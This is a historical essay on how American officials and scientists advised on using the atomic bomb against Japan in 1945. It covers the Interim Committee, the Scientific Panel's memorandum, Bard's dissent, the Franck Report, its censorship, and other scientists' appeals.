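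The members discussed shocking Japan without deciding what the shock should achieve. On 28 May Joseph Grew, the acting Secretary of State and a former ambassador to Japan, had urged Truman to promise that Japan could keep its emperor, which he thought would make surrender more likely. Stimson met Grew and others the next day and sympathised with the idea, but had it postponed. He wrote in his diary that he could not discuss the bomb, which "would govern the whole situation", in front of some of those present. Two days later he discussed the bomb with a group that included no specialist on Japan. Secrecy had kept people who understood the bomb from working with people who understood Japan. Malloy argues that without both kinds of expertise and agreed surrender terms, nobody could match the use of the bomb to a diplomatic aim.

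On 1 June the committee met executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, which had helped build the project's plants. Their evidence strengthened the members' view that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in its capacity to produce bombs. The committee then agreed to advise the Secretary of War, who chaired it, that the bomb should be used against Japan as soon as possible, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and without prior warning. It acknowledged that the final choice of target was "essentially a military decision". The vote was unanimous, but Bard changed his mind within the month.

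### Stimson's report to Truman

Stimson took the recommendations to Truman on 6 June. He advised keeping the bomb secret until it had been used on Japan, and the two men agreed that Truman would stall if the Soviets asked about atomic weapons at the coming conference of Allied leaders in Germany. They also discussed what they might demand from Moscow in return for a later partnership. Burr lists settlements over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria.

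Stimson was uneasy about the air war in general. He told Truman that he did not want the United States to "get the reputation of outdoing Hitler in atrocities", but in the same conversation he presented a plan for an unannounced atomic attack on a plant surrounded by housing. He did not ask Truman to decide whether to use the bomb. By the end of the day, Truman had heard a firm recommendation on timing, target and warning, but the Scientific Panel had not yet submitted any written advice on the bomb's use.

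### The Panel's memorandum of 16 June

On 2 June, Arthur Compton told his staff in Chicago about the committee's conclusions, and a group of them responded with the Franck Report, which argued for a demonstration. That report was already circulating when the Panel took up the question. The Panel's two-page answer, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), came fifteen days after the committee had voted and ten days after Stimson had briefed Truman.

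The Panel began by restating the request from Stimson's side to comment on "the initial use of the new weapon". It accepted the question in that form, which presupposed a first use. It said this use should promote a satisfactory adjustment of international relations and help save American lives in the war with Japan.

In the first numbered paragraph, the physicists recommended that, before any attack, the United States tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that it had made considerable progress on atomic weapons and might have them ready during the war. It should also invite suggestions on how the countries could cooperate so that the development improved international relations. This conflicted with the policy of 6 June, under which Truman would say nothing until after the attack. Atomic Archive interprets the paragraph as supporting military use only after the United States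 had informed its allies. The wording is a little looser, because the physicists did not say what they would advise if the government refused, but they did present the step as a means to both of their aims.

The four physicists reported that their colleagues' opinions ranged from a purely technical demonstration to whatever military use seemed most likely to make Japan surrender. They wrote that supporters of a demonstration wanted to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others hoped that immediate use would save lives and help prevent war itself. The physicists placed themselves "closer to these latter views".

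One of the two judgements in the Panel's conclusion was that it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". Physicists had some authority on what a demonstration would look like, but whether it would end the war depended on the Japanese government. Ending the war was also a high standard. The Chicago scientists wanted a demonstration largely to make international control of the weapon possible, so it could have served their purpose, and the Panel's own first aim, without producing a surrender.

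The physicists also wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". This judgement goes much further than the other, because it rules out options that the memorandum never discusses, such as a warning, an offer about the emperor, or waiting to see the effect of the Soviet Union's entry into the war. They did not explain their reasoning or give any of the practical objections that people had raised over lunch. Their advice also left open whether to attack a city or a military target, since an attack on a naval base, as Marshall had proposed, would have been direct military use.

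In the third paragraph of its report, the Scientific Panel limited its own authority. Its members wrote that, as scientists, they had "no proprietary rights" over the use of atomic energy. They were among the few citizens who had been able to think carefully about it, but they had "no claim to special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" that it raised. This disclaimer is hard to reconcile with the second paragraph, where they gave an opinion on a political and military problem. A reader in Washington could take that opinion as support for the plan to use the bomb and cite the disclaimer to set aside whatever else the scientists wanted.

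Oppenheimer alone signed the memorandum, "for the Panel". Lawrence had proposed a demonstration sixteen days earlier, but the text doesn't show whether he had changed his mind or simply accepted the majority's view.

### The committee's change of line on Russia

On 21 June the Interim Committee considered the Panel's advice and reaffirmed its earlier recommendations on using the bomb. But it changed its position on the Soviet Union, now recommending that Truman tell Stalin at the Potsdam conference that the United States was working on the bomb and expected to use it against Japan.

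Scientists' advice most clearly moved the committee on whether to inform Stalin before the bomb was used, because the committee reversed a position it had taken three weeks before. The Panel's memorandum was probably not the only cause. Harrison reminded Stimson on 26 June that many project scientists wanted Stalin informed beforehand, whether or not they supported the Franck Report. Burr notes that the committee had welcomed the idea because cooperation on atomic energy after the war would require Soviet confidence. Marshall had also spoken in favour of openness on 31 May. Some officials therefore already half agreed with the scientists, and accepting their advice did not delay the attack.

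The committee was less willing to share control with an ally, and at the same meeting it recommended revoking the Quebec Agreement's clause requiring British consent. The clause was still in force on 4 July, when the Combined Policy Committee (1945), the joint body the agreement had set up, recorded Britain's consent to using the bomb against Japan. Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson gave that consent, adding only that the prime minister might wish to discuss the matter with Truman. Even a right of consent did not change the outcome, because Britain also wanted the bomb used.

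Stimson said at that meeting that he had told Truman to watch the atmosphere at Potsdam. If Truman found real frankness on other questions, he might tell Stalin that work on an atomic weapon was going well and that the Americans would soon try to use one. If the attempt succeeded, the allies would need to discuss how to handle the discovery in the interests of world peace. If Stalin pressed for details, Truman could decline to give them. Stimson's advice thus made the Panel's recommendation optional, depending on the mood at Potsdam, and replaced the invitation to suggest forms of cooperation with the promise of a discussion after the attack.

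Truman told Stalin less than that. By his own later account, he casually mentioned on 24 July that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not call it atomic or ask for suggestions, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes the remark as a hint. The scientists had changed the committee's advice, but each person who passed the proposal on removed part of it, until it no longer did what they had intended.

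### Bard's dissent

Unlike most objectors, Ralph Bard had formal standing, as a full member of the committee and a senior Navy official. He had voted for the recommendations of 1 June, but on 27 June, in *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb*, Bard (1945) told Stimson that Japan should have some preliminary warning, "say two or three days in advance of use". His main reasons were the United States' position as "a great humanitarian nation" and the American people's sense of fair play.

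Bard also thought that the Japanese government might be looking for a way to surrender. He suggested that after Potsdam, American emissaries could meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the coast of China. They could explain Russia's position, give some information about the proposed use of atomic power, and pass on any assurances Truman might care to make about the emperor and the treatment of Japan after surrender. Bard doubted that anyone in the country could estimate the plan's chances with much accuracy, and wrote that "the only way to find out is to try it out".

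Bard's proposal met the objection about duds better than a demonstration would have, because talks did not require a bomb to explode in front of an audience. He was also asking the government to consider the bomb together with surrender terms, two questions Stimson had separated on 29 May. But the timing was poor, because he wrote six days after the committee had reaffirmed its advice, and his talks would have started only after a conference that ended on 2 August. The order of 25 July authorised the first attack as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August.

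Harrison sent the memorandum to Stimson on 28 June, and it had no visible effect on the plan. Historians disagree about whether Bard also took his case to Truman. Gar Alperovitz, who argues that Truman had workable alternatives to the bomb, cites evidence that the two spoke and that Truman said he had already examined the question of a warning thoroughly. Barton Bernstein, who thinks Truman never seriously questioned using the bomb, replies that Bard later denied meeting Truman and that the White House appointment logs support the denial. The logs and Bard's denial seem to be the better evidence.

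Even Stimson, the Secretary of War and the committee's chairman, failed with a similar argument. At Potsdam in July he urged Truman to give Japan an assurance about the emperor before using the bomb, and Truman and Byrnes refused. Bard's membership had got his objection to Stimson within a day, faster than any petition from Chicago. But a committee member who dissented alone, after the vote, had no power to reopen the question.

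### Stimson's article of 1947

In February 1947, Harper's Magazine published Stimson's account of the decision, which used the Panel's memorandum to defend the bombing. Criticism of the attacks had been growing, and Conant, who had supplied the wording that described the target, suggested a reply. According to History News Network, McGeorge Bundy wrote most of the article from a memorandum by his father Harvey, Stimson's wartime assistant, and Groves and several senior officials edited the draft. According to Bunk, a website that collects writing on American history, Conant was also one of the editors, and the article's central claim was that the United States had had no choice.

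The article appeared under the name of one elderly statesman, who promised an exact description of events, but several of the people who shaped it had been involved in the decision. Their involvement affects how much weight to give the choice of documents, though it does not make the article false.

Stimson quoted the second and third paragraphs of the Panel's memorandum in full, adding italics to the passage that rejected a demonstration, but left out the first. His readers learned that scientists had disagreed and that the Panel had seen no acceptable alternative to military use, but not that it had wanted Russia, France and China told beforehand. He made clear that he was quoting only some paragraphs, and the omitted one dealt with diplomacy more than with Japan. Still, the omission made a two-part recommendation look like a simple endorsement of the government's actions.

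The order of Stimson's article also made the Panel's part seem larger than it was. Stimson wrote that his discussion, including the quotation, presented "the reasoning of the Interim Committee and its advisers". The physicists had spoken on 31 May and the committee made its recommendation on 1 June, but the Panel did not write its memorandum until 16 June, so the memorandum could not have been among the committee's reasons. Stimson printed the dates of the recommendation and the memorandum, so an attentive reader could work this out.

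The press shortened the story further. *Least Abhorrent Choice*, Time's report on the article, follows a sentence on the risk of a dud with "The scientists agreed" and then the line about no acceptable alternative. That passage omits both the split among the project's scientists and their disclaimer of competence. The description of the target changed too. The committee's notes of 1 June specified workers' homes. Stimson wrote of "houses and other buildings most susceptible to damage", and ten years later the U.S. Army historian described "a military target surrounded by other buildings".

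Stimson said that he had reached his conclusions independently, so the Panel's advice was probably more useful to the government in 1947 than in 1945. Even when advice given in a formal role has no effect, a decision-maker can later cite the consultation, choose which part of the advice to publish, and leave the adviser associated with a decision that had already been made.

### Whether use was ever an open question

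How much the Panel could have achieved depends on whether Truman and Stimson would ever have considered not using the bomb. Malloy, like the Army's historian, finds no evidence that any high-level American authority considered this. In his account, defenders of the decision later constructed the choice between the bomb and an invasion. Arthur Compton similarly recalled that it had seemed from the beginning "a foregone conclusion that the bomb would be used".

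Bernstein similarly holds that Truman "never questioned" the assumption he inherited from Roosevelt. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, calls Truman's role "a decision not to override previous plans". Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin disagree. In Burr's summary, they maintain that Truman made "a real decision" by choosing "between various forms of diplomacy and warfare".

Alperovitz's case rests on the alternatives that officials discussed. He argues that Truman's advisers recognised a "two-step logic": softer surrender terms and a Soviet declaration of war would together have been enough to make Japan give up. Grew's appeal about the emperor, Bard's memorandum and Stimson's efforts at Potsdam show that senior officials considered ways to end the war that might have made the bomb unnecessary. John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, later recalled proposing to Truman on 18 June that the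 United States offer to let Japan keep the emperor and, if that failed, tell Japan about the bomb. The evidence for this conversation is weak because it comes from postwar recollections, and in another version McCloy raised the subject by asking "Why not use the bomb?"

Other historians doubt that the alternatives would have worked. Herbert Bix thinks Japan's leaders would probably not have surrendered even with a promise about the emperor. J. Samuel Walker cites a June 1945 staff paper as evidence that American planners were far from sure a Soviet attack would be enough by itself to bring about surrender. But these arguments are about what Japan would have done. Truman could have faced a real choice even if one of the options would have failed.

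Wellerstein, who returned to Truman's role in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), has argued that the president may not have understood that Hiroshima was a city, and may have taken it for a mainly military target. Truman's diary gives this view some support, because in July he wrote that the targets would be military objectives. Bernstein and Richard Frank had already read the entry as a sign that he either did not grasp the weapon's power or was deceiving himself. If Wellerstein is right, Truman did not knowingly decide to destroy a city, and the committee's talk of a war plant, which Stimson passed on, would have encouraged the mistake.

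The two sides disagree less about the events than about what counts as a decision. Nobody is known to have asked Truman outright whether to use the weapon. But several people made proposals to Stimson or Truman that could have delayed the attack or made it unnecessary, and the two men postponed or rejected them. If those responses count as decisions, the choices still open in June concerned surrender terms, Soviet entry into the war and whether to warn Japan. Nobody asked the Panel for advice on any of these, and it received little of the information it would have needed, but it could have raised them anyway, as Bard did.

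The committee did not return to the subject after the New Mexico test succeeded on 16 July, at least not through its scientists. Three days later, according to its minutes, the Interim Committee (1945) considered a memorandum from Bush and Conant that would ask the Panel to study future research and development.

### Scientists' standing to advise on use

Many people find the Panel's disclaimer persuasive. Physicists knew how to build the bomb, but the decision to use it depended on Japanese politics, the likely toll of an invasion and relations with the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer told a government hearing in 1954 that the Panel "didn't know beans about the military situation", including whether Japan could be made to surrender by other means or whether an invasion was inevitable. Truman, unlike the physicists, also answered to voters. If the scientists had claimed a right to decide because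 they had made the weapon, they would have been taking over a choice that belonged to an elected government.

Some project scientists did feel that building the bomb gave them a right to help determine its use, and the Panel had good reason to deny any proprietary right. The argument from accountability is a reason not to give scientists a veto, but it is not a reason for them to withhold their views when an official asks for them. Stimson had asked them to speak on political matters as well as scientific ones.

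The Panel's argument that it lacked the relevant expertise is weaker than it first appears, because nearly everyone else present lacked it too. An insurance executive, a university president and an Under Secretary of the Navy were no better qualified than the scientists to predict how the Japanese cabinet would respond to a demonstration. The State Department's specialists might have been, but they were not present. Bard's remark that nobody's estimate was worth a great deal was fairer than the Panel's suggestion that others were competent to judge.

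Officials also needed answers to some partly technical questions, including how likely a dud was, what an explosion over open ground would look like, and how soon other countries could build their own bombs. As the Panel pointed out, the scientists had been thinking about the consequences of atomic weapons for longer than almost any official. That experience was a good reason to listen to them, though it gave them no authority over the decision.

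The disclaimer also weakens the Panel's endorsement as much as the Chicago scientists' objections. If physicists had no special competence to judge whether an attack was necessary, their finding of "no acceptable alternative" deserved no special weight, and Stimson should not have relied on it as expert support in 1947. The memorandum would have been more consistent if the physicists had either described what a demonstration could and could not show and left the judgement about alternatives to others, or kept the judgement and dropped the disclaimer.

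After the war, the panel's four members wrote to Stimson about the future of atomic energy. They advised that the nation's safety could not depend wholly or even mainly on its scientific or technical strength. It could rest "only on making future wars impossible". Their "unanimous and urgent recommendation" was that the government take every step and make every international arrangement to that end.

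## The Franck Report, June 1945

Seven scientists in Chicago recommended a demonstration in a sixteen-page paper, which they finished five days before the Scientific Panel rejected the idea. Historians call the paper the Franck Report, after the group's chairman, the physicist James Franck. Its route to Washington is easier to trace than that of most objections because a first draft, the final text, the covering letter and the Panel's memorandum all survive.

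### Why the objection came from Chicago

The Met Lab finished most of its work well before the war ended. Its scientists had built the first reactor, led the design of Hanford's plutonium-production reactors and developed a way to extract the plutonium. As von Hippel and Yoshida recount in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016), some of them then began to consider what nuclear weapons would mean for the future.

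At Los Alamos the hardest work was still going on. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, notes that as Germany's defeat neared, few people there asked whether they should continue. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was a notable exception. When Richard Feynman was asked about it shortly before his death, he said that in the rush to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined.

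The Army also restricted discussion in Chicago, ordering the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes. They booked a small room with a large anteroom and talked there while they waited their turn. One of them, John Simpson, later recalled that he had not known senior colleagues such as Franck and Szilard were exploring the same questions.

The laboratory had also produced an official paper on postwar policy. In July 1944 Zay Jeffries, an industrial metallurgist, wrote to Compton proposing a study of the future uses of atomic energy. Jeffries then chaired a committee of scientists and industrial experts, which submitted its "Prospectus on Nucleonics" (the Jeffries report) on 18 November. "Nucleonics" was the committee's own word for nuclear science and technology.

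Eilbert (2025), in *Nucleonics*, shows that the committee spent much of its discussion on who would run the field at home. Miles Leverett, a chemical engineer from the oil industry, wanted to open it fully to private companies. Lothar Nordheim, a theoretical physicist, feared a private monopoly and proposed a national body of scientific advisers. He thought scientists would be "the only group with real information and no direct bias". Other staff suspected that the large corporations had joined the Manhattan Project to monopolize the industry after the war. The report also expressed a hope for international regulation of atomic weapons.

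"Roots of Dissent", a 1995 article by the historian Matt Price, examines the origins of Chicago's dissent. In Eilbert's summary, Price and other historians agree that the Franck Report grew out of a social and political ferment that they do not find at other project sites. The disputes over companies and secrecy fit this explanation. Price also treats the Jeffries report as a forerunner of the Franck Report's case for international control. By June 1945, some of Chicago's scientists had spent a year arguing about who should control atomic energy, and they were used to thinking that scientists should have a say.

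Many accounts of the report stress individual conscience. Eilbert suggests that this emphasis stems from the report's being kept among Franck's personal papers. Many of those who told the story were also connected to it. Alice Kimball Smith, an early historian of the scientists' movement, edited for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch co-founded, and Frank von Hippel is Franck's grandson. Conscience alone cannot explain the report, since Los Alamos also had doubters in 1944. They had to rely on Parsons, who mocked them, to report their views to Groves, whereas Chicago's director asked his staff to put theirs in writing.

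### Franck's condition and Compton's briefing

Franck shared the 1925 Nobel Prize in Physics. During the First World War he took part in Germany's poison gas programme, first at the front and later testing gas masks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) traces his sense of scientists' social responsibility to that experience and to the influence of Niels Bohr. In 1933 he resigned his professorship in public protest against the Nazi law that dismissed Jewish officials, although his war service exempted him from it.

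When Compton asked him to head the Met Lab's chemistry division, Franck agreed on the condition that, if the bomb was ready before any other country had one, he could present his views on its use to someone at the highest policymaking level (von Hippel, 2010, *James Franck*). Few scientists in the project had a comparable promise. The promise gave Franck a right to be heard but no right of consent, and it depended on Compton, who did not control access to the Secretary of War.

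Compton briefed his staff on 2 June, the day after the Interim Committee's vote, but accounts differ on how much he told them. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) states that he told them the committee had concluded that the bomb should be used as soon as possible and without warning. Byers thinks that he told senior staff about the committee but apparently not that it would advise immediate use. Her version fits the limits on what the Panel's members were allowed to disclose, and the tone of the Franck Report, which treats the use of the bomb as an open question. But the option that Franck's group opposed, using the bomb "without warning on an appropriately selected object in Japan", is close to what the committee had recommended, so the group may have heard something about the recommendation.

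If Byers is right, the scientists did not know that the committee had already given the advice they were trying to influence. Stimson took the recommendation to Truman on 6 June, while the scientists were still writing their report.

Franck wrote his own first draft on 5 June. Von Hippel recounts that Compton set up six panels the next day to consider the postwar implications of nuclear energy, and made Franck chairman of the panel on social and political questions. The Nuclear Museum says the scientists founded the committee themselves. Von Hippel's account is more detailed and draws mainly on a biography of Franck. If it is correct, the group had a formal advisory role within the laboratory but none in Washington.

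The other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Szilard. Stearns appears to be the Joyce Stearns who had surveyed Japanese cities for the Target Committee that spring. Rabinowitch, a chemist who had long worked with Franck, drafted the final text. He later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on whether to use the bomb against Japan. Franck had already written in his draft that the bomb "will probably not be needed to win the war with Japan", so the subject did not come from Szilard alone.

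### The argument

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, began by disclaiming any authority on national or international policy, much as the Scientific Panel did a few days later. But they drew a different conclusion. As "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind did not know about, they thought they were obliged to offer suggestions.

The Franck Report started from the claim that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. British scientists knew almost as much as the Americans, and Russian scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the work within a few years. After the war, the project's own staff would scatter to universities and continue related research. Buying up the world's uranium would not help, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and very probably had large reserves.

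The Franck Report predicted an arms race in which a larger American arsenal would not make the country safe. A rival who feared being outgunned might strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities. The United States was especially exposed because so much of its industry and population was concentrated in a few areas. Without an international agreement, the only protection the scientists could think of was to disperse the cities and industries. They estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the report.

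The scientists thought other governments would want an agreement too, because their cities were just as vulnerable. They saw a lack of trust as the obstacle, so they thought it mattered a great deal how the world first learned of the weapon. If the United States prepared the bomb in secret and then used it without warning, other countries would hardly believe that it wanted to abolish such weapons. The scientists also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight, since ordinary bombing was already reducing its major cities to ashes.

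The Franck Report proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of "all United Nations", then the name for the countries allied against Germany and Japan. America could then tell the world that it had such a weapon, had not used it and was ready to renounce it under adequate supervision.

The scientists left open the possibility that the United States could use the bomb against Japan after the demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved. This might follow an ultimatum telling Japan to surrender or at least to evacuate a certain area. Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, omits this condition and summarises the report as a recommendation not to use the bomb against the Japanese. The scientists objected mainly to an early, unannounced attack.

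The Franck Report also argued that if international control looked unlikely, the United States should perhaps not reveal the bomb at all, even in a demonstration. American scientists were about to begin a new stage of production that could yield a substantial stockpile in five or six years, and other countries would enter the race more slowly if they had to guess whether the bomb worked. The scientists acknowledged that Congress might not pay for a secret weapon nobody had seen, and that news of it might leak and increase distrust abroad.

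Franck's group also sketched how an agreement might work. An international board could ration uranium ore, which would be simple to enforce but would prevent large-scale nuclear power. Or countries could produce as much as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound of uranium, which would require more trust. The scientists called these ideas preliminary and left the details to statesmen and lawyers.

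The proposal had some weaknesses. The scientists themselves expected a demonstration to start the arms race unless an agreement followed almost immediately. They did not explain how dozens of governments would approve an attack, or how long that would take while the fighting continued. They also did not discuss surrender terms, which Bard raised two weeks later. In a 1960 interview that Byers quotes, Szilard said he did not think a demonstration had been "the real issue". He thought ending a war by threatening violence was as immoral as using it, and that the United States should have negotiated.

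### Compton's covering letter

Franck, who had asked for a hearing at the highest level, travelled to Washington on 12 June to give the report to Stimson but did not see him. Von Hippel writes that Franck, Compton and Compton's deputy, Norman Hilberry, found that Stimson was out of town and left the report for him. According to the Nuclear Museum, one of Stimson's aides told Franck that Stimson was out of town, but this was untrue. Franck handed the report to an assistant.

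Compton attached his own letter to the report. In the passage the Nuclear Museum quotes, he told Stimson that the scientists had not mentioned "the probable net saving of many lives". He added that if nobody used the bomb in the current war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one.

Compton's complaint about lives was inaccurate. The Franck Report twice considered the saving of American lives and concluded that the loss of international trust might outweigh it. Von Hippel paraphrases Compton more mildly, as objecting that the report gave too little weight to lives saved. That criticism would have been fair, since the report did not estimate how many soldiers might die if the war went on.

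The argument that using the bomb on a city would warn the world was stronger. Franck's group also wanted to warn the world, but an explosion on a barren island would not have shown what the bomb did to people. Von Hippel and Yoshida, who are sympathetic to the report, accept that a demonstration might not have created as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons as the destruction of two cities did.

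Byers thinks Compton meant the letter to weaken the report's effect. Compton told Stimson that the Scientific Panel would consider the matter and report back within a few days, which suggested that Stimson need not give it much attention. Compton clearly disagreed with Franck on the politics. In 1946 he proposed keeping the peace with a world police force whose aircraft would carry atomic bombs. But his letter could have weakened the report even if it was honest. Compton had commissioned the report, forwarded it with his objections, and was one of the four people who would assess it. Franck's group had no opportunity to answer him.

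### Whether Stimson read it

Historians disagree about whether Stimson saw the report. The Nuclear Museum considers it uncertain. Von Hippel and Yoshida write that Compton sent it to Stimson, who responded by asking the Panel for its collective view. Krepon (2011), an arms control analyst, writes that Stimson and his advisers found the report's recommendations unpersuasive.

Stimson may well have known the report's general argument from Harrison or from Compton's letter without reading the report itself. He knew by late June that project scientists were dissatisfied, because Harrison had written to him about their wish to inform Stalin. Neither the Panel's involvement nor the committee's decision of 21 June proves that he read the report, since Compton's letter had already promised him the Panel's opinion and the committee had the Panel's memorandum to consider.

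Even if Stimson had read the report on the day it arrived, he would have had to reopen a recommendation he had given Truman six days earlier.

The scientists in Chicago received no reply. Rabinowitch later recalled that they could write or speak to Washington but never got a reaction, and that he felt "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". They could not tell whether officials had rejected their argument or never considered it, so they had no objections to answer. Some of them turned to a petition the following month.

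### How the purpose of the demonstration changed

Von Hippel and Yoshida argue that the Panel rejected a different proposal from the one Franck's group had made. The Chicago scientists wanted to show the bomb to America's allies in order to prepare for arms control after the war. The Panel asked whether a demonstration was likely to end the war, which made Japan's government the audience. Having changed the purpose, it could dismiss the idea on the ground that no demonstration was likely to make Japan surrender.

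Von Hippel and Yoshida also consider whether a demonstration for Japan could have worked. One possibility was a night explosion over the middle of Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometres across. The fireball would have been brightest after about a second and a half and faded to a tenth of that brightness after eight seconds. Few officials would have happened to see it, and it would have left no lasting evidence of the bomb's power. An explosion over one of the forested mountain areas within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have left burned and fallen trees across an area three kilometres wide. Von Hippel and Yoshida think this might have influenced Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of two distant cities, though they admit that nobody can know.

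Their argument that the Panel changed the question is persuasive as a comparison of the two documents, but it needs some qualification. The Panel's memorandum mentioned the original purpose, and its advice to inform other powers beforehand kept part of the Chicago scientists' aim. The two purposes also partly overlapped, since Franck's group had suggested an ultimatum to Japan after the demonstration. The abstract of Smith's *Case study* (1976) describes the Chicago proposals as meant both to induce Japan's surrender and to preserve America's moral authority.

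It is also unclear whether it was the Panel that changed the question. According to the 2016 article, Stimson asked for the Panel's view after receiving the report. Von Hippel's 2010 article follows Compton's memoir and places the request at the meeting of 31 May. Compton recalled that he suggested a demonstration there (the official history credits Lawrence), and that the Panel was then asked to find one that might "bring the war to an end". If he remembered correctly, the officials at that meeting had made ending the war the test before Franck wrote his draft, and the Panel answered the question it was given. The evidence for this is thin, because Compton published the memoir eleven years later and the Panel's memorandum refers only to a request for comment on the bomb's "initial use".

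On either account, the proposal's supporters had not chosen the standard by which the Panel judged it.

It is unclear whether the original proposal would have prevented an arms race. Von Hippel reports that Stalin gave his nuclear programme high priority only after Hiroshima, which supports Franck's fear that a surprise attack would speed up the race. But the historian David Holloway, whom von Hippel quotes, argues that Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the United States did. Von Hippel accepts that this may be so but suggests that better relations might still have limited the size of the arsenals. The American arsenal had passed 30,000 warheads by the mid-1960s.

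### Censorship and publication

The report remained secret until after the war. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Manhattan Project to declassify it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, explains that the request was part of a campaign by Chicago scientists for a law to put atomic energy under civilian control. In February the project's officials gave Rabinowitch a list of eight changes, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a censored version that May.

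Some of the changes protected technical information. The officials removed references to thorium, a possible source of bomb material that Groves was secretly trying to buy up around the world. They also changed the description of the bomb from "a million times more destructive" than a rocket bomb to "a thousand times", probably because the larger figure hinted at a hydrogen bomb.

Other cuts were political. The officials deleted the sentence on the "fateful importance" of how the world first learned about the bomb, and another warning that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an agreement. They also removed the closing appeal to treat the use of the bomb as a question of long-term national policy. They replaced the scientists' statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" with a milder phrase about considerations of military tactics.

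Officials obliterated one sentence of the Franck Report so thoroughly that Wellerstein could not read it until he examined an original copy in 2014. It appears to express a fear that an attack without warning might lead other countries to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though he is unsure of the word "nascent". He found no security reason for removing the sentence, and he thinks the officials made most of their changes for political reasons, while Congress was debating who should control atomic energy.

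The published text also differed from the original in other ways. *The "Franck Report"* (1945), an edited version that seems to follow the *Bulletin*'s, omits the scientists' doubt that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist. By 1946 many Americans believed that the bombs had done so. Wellerstein could not establish who made the changes that were not on the official list, so the scientists may have made some of them.

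Publication gave the report readers it had lacked in 1945. Kutchesfahani calls it the seminal document on nuclear arms control, though the Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that histories of the Manhattan Project usually give it only a few paragraphs. The group behind it also found a way to make its case without going through Compton or the War Department. After the war, about nine in ten Met Lab scientists joined the new Atomic Scientists of Chicago, and the Franck Report group became the core of its *Bulletin*, which Rabinowitch edited until his death in 1973.

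## The Szilard petition, the Chicago poll and private appeals

Franck's group wrote its report because Compton had asked his staff for their views. Most other objectors had not been asked. Some approached politicians through well-connected friends, an engineer in New York wrote to the president, and a physicist left Los Alamos. In July 1945 about 150 people signed petitions. Lack of access was not always the obstacle, since Niels Bohr spoke to both Roosevelt and Churchill.

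### Bohr's appeal in 1944

Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to consider sharing atomic technology with other countries, including the Soviet Union, as a basis for international control. According to Byers, the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter arranged for Bohr to see Roosevelt, who listened sympathetically and wanted to know what Churchill thought. Churchill angrily rejected the idea when Bohr saw him in London. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and signed an aide-memoire turning down the proposal.

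In the same document, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". Bohr had therefore reached the two most powerful people involved almost a year before Hiroshima, while they still described using the bomb as only a possibility. But neither had asked for his advice, and Roosevelt could be sympathetic without promising anything. Once Roosevelt had made his answer depend on Churchill's, Bohr needed to persuade both men.

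When Albert Einstein learned that Bohr had failed, he suggested that the two of them inform leading scientists they knew in other key countries. Bohr thought they should obey the wartime security rules, so he gave up the only route that did not depend on Roosevelt and Churchill, though it would have meant disclosing military secrets.

### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British scientists, left at the end of 1944. He had joined the work because he feared a German bomb, and by then it was clear that Germany would not build one.

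Rotblat could leave the project without anyone's agreement, but his departure had no visible effect on anyone else's participation. The laboratory could manage without him, and secrecy kept him from explaining his reasons publicly until after the war, by which time the decision had been made. He later became president of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss disarmament and world affairs, and received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

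### Brewster's letter to the president

Oswald C. Brewster was an engineer at the Kellex Corporation, a contractor that worked on separating uranium isotopes. On 24 May 1945, after Germany's defeat, he wrote a letter of about 3,000 words to Truman, Stimson and Byrnes and sent it through Army channels. Mitchell (2023) recounts what happened to the letter in *The Amazing Saga of Manhattan Project Engineer*.

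Brewster predicted that an atomic bomb would easily destroy any large city, spread dangerous radiation and drive other countries to build their own. He thought even America's closest allies would want one, because they could not know how friendly the United States would be in ten or twenty years. He could accept a demonstration on a target in Japan but preferred that the United States not use the bomb at all. He admitted that this was an "unpopular and minority view" and that some people might call it treason.

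Brewster also objected that Truman's advisers had tied their careers to the project and had to justify spending $2 billion on it, and he asked the president to seek "disinterested counsel" elsewhere. His objection had merit, since Bush, Conant and Karl Compton sat on the Interim Committee and all four members of the Scientific Panel had worked on the bomb. Bard, the Interim Committee member who later dissented, had less invested in the project.

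Stimson read the letter and passed it to Marshall as a "remarkable document" from an "honest man", wanting Marshall to feel "the impress of its logic". Mitchell writes that Stimson then gave it to Truman himself, but Mitchell found no sign that Truman read it or discussed it with anyone. The minutes of the Interim Committee's meeting on 31 May seem to show that neither Stimson nor Marshall mentioned it. The next day the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible.

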